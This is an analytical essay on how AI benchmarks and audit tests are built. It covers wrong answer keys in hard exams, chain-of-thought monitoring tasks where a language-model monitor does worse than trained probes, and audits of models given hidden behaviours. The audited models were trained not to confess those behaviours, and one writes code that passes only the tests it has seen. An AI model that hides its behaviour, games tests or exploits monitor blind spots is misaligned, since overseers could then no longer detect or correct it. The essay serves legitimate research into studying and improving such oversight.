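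A question with a wrong key survives this filter unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the author, which is unlikely when the answer is a number or a formula. By the label-noise formula given earlier, a filter that passes 13,000 of 70,000 attempts can multiply the share of wrong keys by up to about five, so 3% among the submissions could become 16% among the questions sent for review. (The real factor is uncertain, because some attempts were repeats of the same question.)

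The exact-match rule also removes useful evidence that a key is right. If someone else works on a problem independently and reaches the recorded answer, that answer is probably correct, but the exam excluded every exact-match question for which a model had done this. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, accepts a question if at most three of five models solve it. Questions with wrong keys pass this looser rule too, but they should make up a smaller share of the accepted questions because more sound questions also pass.

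This left the human reviewers to catch the errors, and five minutes is not long enough to verify a research-level derivation.

### What the audits found

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, published the best-known audit in July 2025. It used human review and AI-backed analysis to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

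Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, estimating that the rate at which experts disagree with the answer key is 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The estimate rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to count against a question, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from the counting rule. They also argue that some answers draw on contributors' own research experience, which a literature search can't confirm. This is a fair objection to FutureHouse's method, but an answer that other experts can't confirm is a weak basis for marking a model wrong.

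Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question's problem, answer and rationale separately, while several strong models each attempted the question eight times. Internal experts then decided whether the question could be kept unchanged, and 668 passed. For flawed questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams and several models proposed corrections, and internal experts decided on the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge to judge them.

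More than 668 answers in the exam are right, because the 1,143 revisions include questions with a correct answer but a faulty rationale, which has no effect on scores. Rescoring the models gives a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues report average gains of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam, and of 30 to 40 points on questions whose problem or answer they had repaired. The table gives their results for text-only questions.

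| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
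| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole exam is 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. This implies that the repaired questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam. The paper's text and table differ by as much as one point on some of the gains, but this hardly affects the estimate. The uncertain questions may contain more errors.

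Correcting the exam did not change the models' overall ranking, but it narrowed the gaps somewhat. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. None of these models was used in the original filter, so the results are weak evidence about whether the wrong keys had put the filtering models at a particular disadvantage.

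Wrong keys also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Each model stated its confidence in every answer, and Zhai and colleagues measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Before the repairs, many of its confident, correct answers had counted as mistakes.

### The filter or the difficulty

After correction, every model scores higher on the repaired questions than on the whole exam. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, scores 43% on the repaired questions and 29% on the whole exam. I would expect this pattern if many of the repaired questions were never especially hard and entered the exam because their original answer keys were wrong.

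Two other explanations are possible. The experts saw the models' answers while making repairs, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give. The rest of the exam still contains the 689 uncertain questions, whose faults may lower scores.

Reviewers in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, had to outline their own approach before they read the reference solution. This makes them less likely to accept a plausible error. Showing experts the models' answers only after they had settled on their own would give similar protection against the first problem.

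None of the audits can show how many errors the filter caused. Question writers make more mistakes on very hard questions, and reviewers catch fewer of them, so an exam this hard would contain wrong keys even if the organisers had not used models to filter the questions. The most useful comparison would be with questions that experts find equally hard but that the organisers chose without looking at any model's answers.

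FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems by professional mathematicians, gives some idea of how much difficulty could matter. In June 2026 its publisher corrected or removed 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The rate was 43% in the three lower tiers (128 of 300) and 38% in Tier 4 (19 of 50). Tier 4 contributors had a direct incentive to defeat a model, since they were paid $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, as Scientific American reported. Tier 4 still had no higher an error rate than the lower tiers. But 50 problems are a small sample, and the lower tiers were also meant to be hard for models.

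Easier benchmarks can have many faults too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks that models had nearly mastered. They found faults in 9% of the questions from GSM8K, which contains primary-school maths problems, and dropped 16 to 34% of the questions from three reading tests. These are minimum figures, because they inspected a question only if at least one model had missed it.

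Most of the faulty questions in the older benchmarks, though, were ambiguous or badly written. Sound questions with a wrong recorded answer made up at most 2.4% of any sample for which Vendrow and colleagues give a count. In Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, wrong recorded answers are common. Reviewers judged the answer invalid for 37% of the maths questions that did not pass the first stage of HLE-Verified, and for 38% of those in biology and medicine.

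Filtering for questions that models fail would produce this difference, because a question with a wrong key almost always passes the filter. Question difficulty could also produce it, since people rarely make mistakes when writing answer keys for primary-school sums. The filter must have raised the share of wrong keys, because it mostly removed questions where a model's answer matched the key, but how much of the final error rate this explains is unknown.

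### Using model failures to find errors

The tendency of wrong keys to gather among a model's failures is useful to anyone trying to clean a benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues relied on it when they decided which questions to inspect. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, make the search more precise with an extended version of the formula behind AdvScore. The chance that a model gives the recorded answer is

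P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(γ(β − θ))

The symbols β, θ and γ mean the same as before. The new terms are c, the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d, the chance that an extremely strong one does. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models will more often choose a different answer, and d will be close to 0. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the question if the formula fits better with d at 0.

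They applied this to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. Among all flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. This implies that about 6 or 7% of the items they analysed have one of these problems. GPT-5.4 judged the items by weighing assessments from several strong models, so the figures may not reflect errors that those models share.

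The method is harder to use on Humanity's Last Exam. It works best when weaker models sometimes match a wrong key and stronger ones don't. On an exact-match question that every early model missed, a wrong key can look just like a problem too hard for all of them. As models improve, wrong keys should become easier to spot, because strong models will start to agree on an answer that differs from the key.

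Questions with known wrong keys can also help detect models fitted too closely to a benchmark. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score answers, agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test.

### Current scores

Models now get most of the exam right. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, and the higher count from HLE-Verified would lower that score further. Differences between the best models' scores may therefore soon depend on how they respond to faulty questions.

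The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how the company tests models, describes an even split between reasoning and knowledge questions and lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond without tools, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). That score is not directly comparable with Fable's 74.2%, because Fable used tools and answered a different set of questions.

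## Reasoning-trace tasks chosen because a language-model monitor falls short

Ivanova and colleagues chose whole tasks for their chain-of-thought tests, based on how badly an existing method did on them, whereas Humanity's Last Exam selected single questions.

Developers often have a second language model, called a *monitor*, read the chain of thought and flag signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat. This needs no training, and the monitor can look for almost anything its user can describe, but it can only find what the text reveals. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading reasoning in response to ordinary prompts that were not meant to trick the model. Such cases were rare, and most of the reasoning was informative. The paper recommends using the chain of thought to flag unreliable answers, not to certify good ones.

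*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* presents nine tasks on which a monitor using GPT-5.2 does poorly, at least on unfamiliar data. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built the tasks to encourage tools that find what a reader would miss, because existing tests were too easy for monitors.

### Four requirements for a task

A task should be *objective*, meaning that each item has a reliable, reproducible answer. One run of the model is not enough to establish that answer, because a model that names 37 when asked for a number between 1 and 100 may still tend to pick high numbers. The researchers therefore run the model many times from the same point and base most of their labels on the results.

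A task should also be *tractable*, meaning that an ideal tool could in principle get every item right, and *free of confounders*, which are shortcuts to the answer. For example, if a task hid the beginning of the reasoning and asked about it, activations from the later text would still carry information about the hidden part. This would give a method that reads activations a shortcut unavailable to a monitor.

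Finally, a task should be *nontrivial*, meaning that existing methods do not already solve it on unfamiliar data. Ivanova and colleagues apply this requirement unequally, giving low priority to a task that GPT-5.2 can solve by reading but worrying less if a classifier trained for that one task gets a perfect score, since there would still be room for a more general tool. This makes sense for their purpose, but it biases any comparison between monitors and classifiers, because tasks that monitors solve easily tend to be dropped while those that classifiers solve easily can stay.

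Requiring tasks to be tractable can add to the bias. The simplest way to show that a task is possible is to find a method that does well on it, and if the monitor does badly, that method has to be something other than the monitor.

The researchers redesigned one task because monitors were too good at it. The task is to tell whether a model worked out an answer itself or copied it from a hint in the prompt. In earlier versions the hint could be wrong, and monitors scored above 0.96 out of 1, often because they only had to check whether the model's answer was correct. In the final version the hint is always right, so this check no longer helps. There is a good case for this change whatever its effect on the monitors, because the task isn't meant to test whether they can answer the question. The researchers also attributed the hint to a Stanford professor instead of the user, which made the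 task notably harder without removing any obvious shortcut.

### Predicting when a model will stop reasoning

Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, tends to check its work repeatedly. In one example it solves a problem about ice-cream flavours, gets 16, and checks itself 13 times before answering, without ever changing its mind. The task is to read part of such a chain of thought and predict whether Qwen will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

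The researchers built the test set as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the passages in which Qwen states a final answer. Every candidate excerpt ends just before one of these passages, so Qwen often seems about to finish even when it will go on to check its work again.
2. Qwen continued each excerpt 50 times. The label is "yes" if it stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 of the runs. The label is "no" if, in at least 45 runs, it went on for more than 200 tokens or never stopped.
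3. They discarded every excerpt that met neither condition.
4. If one chain of thought had several "yes" excerpts, they kept the least obvious one, where Qwen took longest on average to stop.
5. They balanced the two labels among excerpts of similar length and within each maths problem, so that neither length nor topic would give the answer away.

This left 58 test items, half of them "yes".

Dropping the mixed cases makes the labels reliable. If Qwen had an 80% chance of stopping in the required range, the excerpt would have only about a 5% chance of reaching 45 out of 50. But a tool in real use would also encounter cases where either outcome is plausible, and the scores don't measure how well it would handle them.

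The choice of excerpts makes the text misleading. In every item, Qwen is about to state an answer, so a reader who doesn't know its habits has good reason to expect the reasoning to end. But none of the five selection steps uses GPT-5.2's mistakes, so the monitor is not bound to fail, unlike BERT, which was bound to fail on the questions that people wrote to fool it.

The researchers compared GPT-5.2, used as a monitor, with several trained classifiers. Some versions of the monitor received only a description of the task, and others also received a few labelled examples. Some answered yes or no, while others gave a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers converted to a yes or no using a cut-off.

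Most of the classifiers were *probes*, small models that learn to predict a label from another model's activations, in this case Qwen's. A linear probe used the activations at the end of the excerpt, and an attention probe combined activations from nearly the whole text. A third probe used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into simpler features. The last classifier, TF-IDF, used only how often words appeared in the text, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.

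The researchers trained these classifiers on 46,160 excerpts. Running Qwen 50 times for each would have taken a lot of compute, so they labelled each excerpt by how far it ended before the point where Qwen had stopped in a single run. The label was "yes" if the excerpt ended 25 to 55 tokens before that point and "no" if it ended at least 300 tokens before it.

### Two ways to score the answers

The main score is called g-mean²:

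g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

G-mean² is the true-positive rate (the share of "yes" items that a method labels "yes") multiplied by the true-negative rate (the share of "no" items that it labels "no"). A perfect method scores 1, and flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which counts as chance. A method that always answers "yes" is right half the time on a balanced test, but its g-mean² is zero because its true-negative rate is zero.

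The monitors came close to doing that. When asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to 97% of the items without examples and to all of them with examples. The versions that gave scores did so for 76% and 67% of the items when the researchers set the cut-off on maths problems, and for 93% when they set it on chemistry questions. Repeated changes to the prompts did not fix this.

A method that answers "yes" to 93% of a balanced test cannot get a good g-mean², even if it labels all 29 "yes" items correctly. It must also answer "yes" to about 25 of the 29 "no" items, so its score is 4/29, or 0.14, which is worse than flipping a coin.

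The second score, AUC (area under the curve), doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen "yes" item a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitors scored 0.60 to 0.62 with the maths cut-off and examples, while every probe scored above 0.90 even after training on unfamiliar data. With 58 items, an AUC of 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way. The monitors may therefore have been guessing, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.3 between them and the probes.

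### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

Because classifiers can learn quirks of their training data, Ivanova and colleagues give more weight to results on unfamiliar data. For most tasks, they trained the classifiers on one kind of problem and tested them on another, such as training on moral dilemmas and testing on practical questions about physical objects. For predicting when Qwen stops, they kept the maths test but trained on a mixture of chemistry, ethics, reading comprehension and general reasoning.

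The table summarises the seven main tasks, with g-mean² scores where the researchers give them. In the second task, Google's Gemma 3 27B has a command that supposedly deletes it, and a user keeps telling it that its answers are wrong.

| Task | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Will Qwen stop reasoning soon? | Classifiers far ahead | Classifiers far ahead, monitors below chance |
| Will Gemma delete itself? | Linear and autoencoder probes ahead | Linear and autoencoder probes ahead |
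| Will Qwen report more or less confidence than usual? | Classifiers ahead, but none above 0.48 | All near chance or below |
| Is Qwen agreeing just to please the user? | Best monitor 0.83, linear probe 0.81 | Monitors and probes near chance, TF-IDF falls least |
| Did Qwen copy the professor's hint? | Monitors 0.77, classifiers 0.60 to 0.66 | Attention probe 0.67, monitor without examples 0.46, TF-IDF 0.40 |
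| Is this an unusual answer for Qwen? | Monitors ahead of probes | Most methods near chance |
| Is this chain of thought unusually long for Qwen? | Monitors and attention probe ahead | Monitors and attention probe ahead |

Averaged over the seven tasks, every classifier beats every monitor on unfamiliar data. The researchers warn that seven tasks are not many, and much of the lead comes from the first two. The classifiers are only slightly ahead by the median, which is less affected by a couple of extreme results.

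The other two tasks are to estimate how undecided a model is partway through its reasoning and to pick the sentences that matter most for its answer. On the first, the attention probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar data, and the monitors explained about 25%. On unfamiliar data, every method did worse than predicting the average.

### Why the monitors fell behind

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, but it is hard to say how much because they don't give a full comparison of monitors and classifiers on the tasks they left out. Another experiment shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the same partial reasoning and report which answer, if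 any, could be inferred from it.

Of the two popular benchmarks used, MMLU mostly tests recall of facts, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before it was clear from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same pace. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For a second model, GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227.

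A builder looking for tasks where monitors fall short would keep MMLU and pass over GPQA-Diamond, and the probe would then look much more useful. (The monitor also had a narrower job than the probe. Boppana and colleagues let it decline to answer so that it wouldn't solve the questions from its own knowledge, which would have been easiest on MMLU.)

Training data explains another part of the gap. The classifiers that predict when Qwen will stop were trained on 46,160 examples, while GPT-5.2 had a handful or none. TF-IDF trained on the same examples as the probes but saw only the text, and it still far outperformed the monitors on this task. So the text contained useful signals that GPT-5.2 missed, and the probes' lead over the monitors is not good evidence that the task requires access to the model's internals. A fairer test would compare the probes with a language model trained on the same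 examples.

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, found a similar advantage for training on two other tasks. They trained models to predict, from a single chain of thought, how likely another model was to repeat its answer on a new run and which parts of the prompt its answer depended on. The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning without training on the task.

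Each forecaster also benefited from starting as a copy of the model whose behaviour it had to predict, since starting from random weights made it less accurate. But training only a small output layer on top of the copy gave worse results than training the whole network. Levy and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought contains patterns that don't follow from the ordinary meaning of the words, so a reader has to learn them.

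Poor cut-offs account for some of the rest. The monitor that gave scores without seeing any examples read the same 58 excerpts in both conditions, but its share of "yes" answers rose from 76% to 93%, mainly because the researchers had set the cut-off on different questions. In the Gemma task, the probes and the scoring monitors had similar AUCs, so the monitors ranked the conversations about as well as the probes did and performed worse mostly because of their cut-offs.

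Classifiers had this problem too. The attention probe that predicted Qwen's reported confidence had an AUC of 0.6 but a g-mean² near zero on unfamiliar data. For the first two tasks in the table, the researchers set each cut-off using 32 to 58 items, so chance could have affected the cut-offs considerably.

If a developer can adjust the cut-off on data from the setting where the tool will be used, AUC is the better guide to what it could achieve. If the tool has to work as delivered, g-mean² is the better score because it penalizes a bad cut-off.

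### What the tasks leave out

Ivanova and colleagues do not claim that probes or TF-IDF are better than language models for monitoring. They point out that training gives the classifiers a natural advantage but requires collecting data. They also acknowledge that each task uses only one model, either Qwen or Gemma, so the results may not carry over to other models.

Some shortcuts remain. In the task about agreeing to please the user, Qwen tends to be less certain of its answer when the user's opinion sways it. A method that measures only this uncertainty gets an AUC of 0.83 on unfamiliar data, close to the best methods tested. A tool could therefore do well on this task without detecting whether Qwen is agreeing to please the user.

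Their main reservation is that most of the tasks don't resemble real deployment, largely because monitors already do well on tasks that do. A developer deciding what to run on a deployed model would want to know how probes compare with monitors on realistic tasks. The probes might do just as well there, or much worse. Some audits of models with hidden behaviours have compared tools without choosing the cases this way.

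The tasks are still useful for developing a tool to use alongside a monitor. But the monitor's low scores on them may be partly due to chance, as in the constructed example, so a new tool should be compared with the monitor on new items.

### Better readers in the later version

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests stronger readers on nine tasks: monitors with optimised prompts, human reviewers, and a language-model agent that can use interpretability tools to examine a model's internals. The optimised monitors and the human reviewers often did no better than chance.

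The earlier results could have been due to GPT-5.2 or to badly written prompts, and the researchers had said that a better combination of model and prompt might exist. The new results make that explanation less likely. The human scores also provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the monitor used to choose the tasks. But people may share one of the monitor's limitations, since reviewers who hadn't studied many of Qwen's chains of thought wouldn't have known its habits either.

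*When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, the five-task version, stressed that methods trained for a task could perform strongly while standard monitors struggled to generalise. The ICML version is more cautious about trained classifiers, reporting that they, the agent and monitors each win on different tasks. A monitor can still come first on a task that the builders chose because monitors do badly on it, if every other method does worse.

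The researchers also combined all the methods into an ensemble. They made the selection on familiar data and scored the result on unfamiliar data, so that luck in the selection would not raise the score. The ensemble beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks, but that was a fairly easy standard to beat because the reviewers often performed at chance. The researchers present the ensemble as a lower bound for future tools to improve on.

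## Audits of models with hidden or unexplained behaviours

Ivanova and colleagues mostly left out tasks that a language model could solve by reading. Three other 2026 projects that test tools for reading a model's internals each handled the easy cases differently. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models in AuditBench until easy cases became rare. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) kept the easy cases as a separate group, and *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) left them in with the rest.

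### Training the models not to confess

To build AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, one of 14 behaviours each. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everybody else normally. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations in which an assistant shows it and others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that has it. The models trained on documents then played the part of that fictional model.

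The benchmark released by Sheshadri and colleagues contains 56 models, which combine 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the models not to confess. They reported that before the training against confession, models trained on conversations confessed in about 9% of tests and models trained on documents in about 51%. For that training, an automated attacker drew confessions from a language model playing the part of a model with the hidden behaviour, and another model rewrote those replies to remove the admission. In the weaker version, the models learned to imitate the rewritten replies. In the stronger version, they also learned to avoid the original confessions, which lowered the rate to 1 or 2%. Asking the models directly therefore fails on nearly all of them by design.

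The researchers later found a fault in the data for the stronger training, retrained the affected models and repeated every audit. The results below come from the corrected models.

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. At the end of each audit it makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them describes the implanted behaviour. It audits each model 16 times with chat alone and 16 times with each of 12 extra tools, which gives 13 configurations.

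Four of the tools are black-box methods. The auditor can write the start of the model's reply (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message, have it continue plain text outside any conversation, or read summaries from Petri, an automated testing program. Three more tools run the first three methods in batches, with a helper model writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time.

The other five tools are white-box methods. One lists features from a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens turns activations from the middle of the model into the words they would predict. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The last two add a fixed pattern to the activations to steer the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing.

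| Auditor's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat and text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages in batches | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of these three methods without batches | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

On average, the five white-box tools did about as well as chat alone. Steering towards honesty lowered that average, but the other four tools still averaged only about 39%.

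### Why black-box tools still did best

The training against confession did not remove the behaviours, so the auditor could still reliably find some of them, such as flattery, just by chatting with the model.

Some black-box methods also get around the training. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor discover that one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. But when the auditor had the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor therefore tested how the model treated such people, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Text completion worked especially well on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of audits, probably because the task resembles their training.

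Training against confession puts chat at a disadvantage, so it should make any other tool look more useful. The white-box tools still came well behind the best black-box ones, which makes the result more convincing than a white-box win on the same models would have been. Their lead over chat also did not grow when the models became more secretive:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average white-box gain over chat |
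|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training, so part of this pattern may come from settings that suit those models best.

The comparison also favours the batch tools because the auditor can give them a hint about what to look for, while the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle always report on the same 50 general prompts. More flexible versions of these three might do better.

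Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to act on useful evidence from its tools, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, when one model wrote code that worked only for the specific tests it had seen, the sparse autoencoder picked up features about programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. Black-box tools had similar problems. The auditor never used plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it, and the batch version probably helped by doing more of the work for the auditor.

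The choice of comparison can make a white-box tool look much better. On one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits, the sparse autoencoder in 8 and the activation oracle in 14. Two of the batch tools each found it in 15, so comparing the white-box tools only with chat would overstate the evidence for reading internals.

### How the training method changes the results

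All of AuditBench's models got their behaviours from extra training on a narrow topic, which may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted or unnatural behaviour in order to study it.)

They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the seven training methods they used so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. This meant a white-box tool could not do better on one model just because that model's habit was stronger. AuditBench does not match its models in this way.

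The tools' success varied widely, and which training method made a habit easiest to find depended on the habit. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the developer's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one habit the researchers tested, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation.

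Another 96 models learned a habit by imitating the replies of a model that already had it. When that model had learned the habit through training, activation oracles identified the habit in its imitators in 16.3% of tests on average, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Tools could therefore have scored quite differently on AuditBench if Sheshadri and colleagues had implanted the same behaviours another way.

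Szablewski and colleagues also used a black-box filter. They had a language model guess each habit from replies to unrelated prompts, and it did fairly well on some of the submarine models trained on documents. They left those models and several related ones out of the main results because the habit was visible without special tools. This does little harm to their comparison of training methods. But the remaining models can't be used to estimate how often an auditor needs white-box tools, because they exclude the clearest cases where ordinary replies were enough.

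### Models that do or do not explain themselves

In Pando, each of 720 small models makes yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on ten facts, such as its colour and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule along with each decision, a third learned to explain a false rule based on entirely different facts, and a third learned to give only the decision.

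An auditor sees ten cases with the model's decisions, works out a rule and predicts the model's decisions on 90 others. The auditor may also receive one kind of extra information about the same ten cases. In plain asking, the researchers add "yes, because" or "no, because" after each case, matching the model's decision, and let the model continue. The best white-box method, relevance patching (RelP), works back from the decision and scores how much each fact contributed to it.

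Zhong and colleagues designed the groups to expose what they call the *elicitation confounder*. If an auditor can learn the behaviour just by questioning the model, a white-box tool may seem to have found something hidden when it reveals the same behaviour. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the tool with an auditor who has asked the model and received its explanation.

They also derive a limit on what a tool can add to asking. Let D be the ten known decisions, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. The auditor has to predict the model's decision Y on a new case X. Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, along with the new case. Then

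0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already knows everything else. The limit makes sense because a tool can improve the best guess only by changing the probability of "yes" or "no". The average improvement can't be larger than the average change in that probability, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of I.

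If an explanation reveals the whole rule, the tool has nothing to add, so the limit on its gain is zero. In other cases the limit is loose, since as little as 0.007 bits of new information per decision would allow a gain of up to five percentage points. The limit also applies to an ideal predictor, whereas a real auditor might benefit from a tool that restates known information more clearly.

The table shows the average accuracy on new cases. The last two rows are calculated from the first three and rounded.

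| Models' explanations | No extra information | Asking | RelP | RelP's lead over asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% | −2.4 |
| Absent | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% | +3.3 |
| Misleading | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% | +5.6 |
| All three groups | 74.3% | 77.1% | 79.3% | +2.2 |
| Without the faithful group | 75.0% | 74.8% | 79.2% | +4.5 |

The faithful group shows how the elicitation confounder works. Asking the model raises accuracy by 8.8 points over no extra information, while RelP raises it by 6.4. Without the comparison to asking, RelP's gain would look like a clear success for reading internals.

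A benchmark builder might drop the faithful group, reasoning that nobody needs special tools for models that explain themselves. RelP's average lead would then rise from about 2.2 points to about 4.5. RelP's own accuracy would hardly change, so nearly all of the increase would come from removing the cases where asking the model works best.

Which average is more useful depends on the models an auditor expects to examine. Pando has equal numbers of models in each group by design. If about 65% of the models gave faithful explanations and the rest were split equally between the absent and misleading groups, asking and RelP would have the same average accuracy. That percentage is approximate because Pando reports margins of about two points either way for each accuracy.

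Dropping easy rules has a similar effect. Among models without explanations, asking slightly outperformed RelP on rules that use a single fact, 97.0% to 96.6%. Dropping those rules would raise RelP's average lead in this group from 3.3 points to 4.5.

These figures compare RelP with asking as alternatives. No auditor in the main experiment received both, so the figures don't show how much RelP would add for someone who had already asked.

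Access to internals generally did not help much. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how parts of a model influence each other, gave no reliable benefit over the ten decisions alone. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that some of the tools gave to the facts in the car-buying task. With RelP, 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether a fact was part of the rule. With the logit lens, only 2% did, while 47% depended on which fact it was, because the logit lens was mostly picking up the contents of the question.

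The baseline in Pando may be weaker than it needs to be. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the car-buying models trained without explanations and found that training had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. One released model gave no reason when asked for one. The 76.4% accuracy from asking may partly reflect this damage, and a model without it might reveal more of its rule even if it had not been trained to explain it.

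Damage to a model's general abilities can also make white-box tools less effective. Wang and colleagues retrained the same 80 models with a different method, which restored much of their general ability. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

The project by Karvonen and colleagues avoids artificial training altogether. They built a system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which looks for odd behaviours in ordinary models and tests what causes them:

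1. A model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers it gave the wrong range for the function's results.
3. An agent changes one thing in the prompt, has the model answer 30 more times and counts how often the behaviour occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments. When it renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 answers.
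4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

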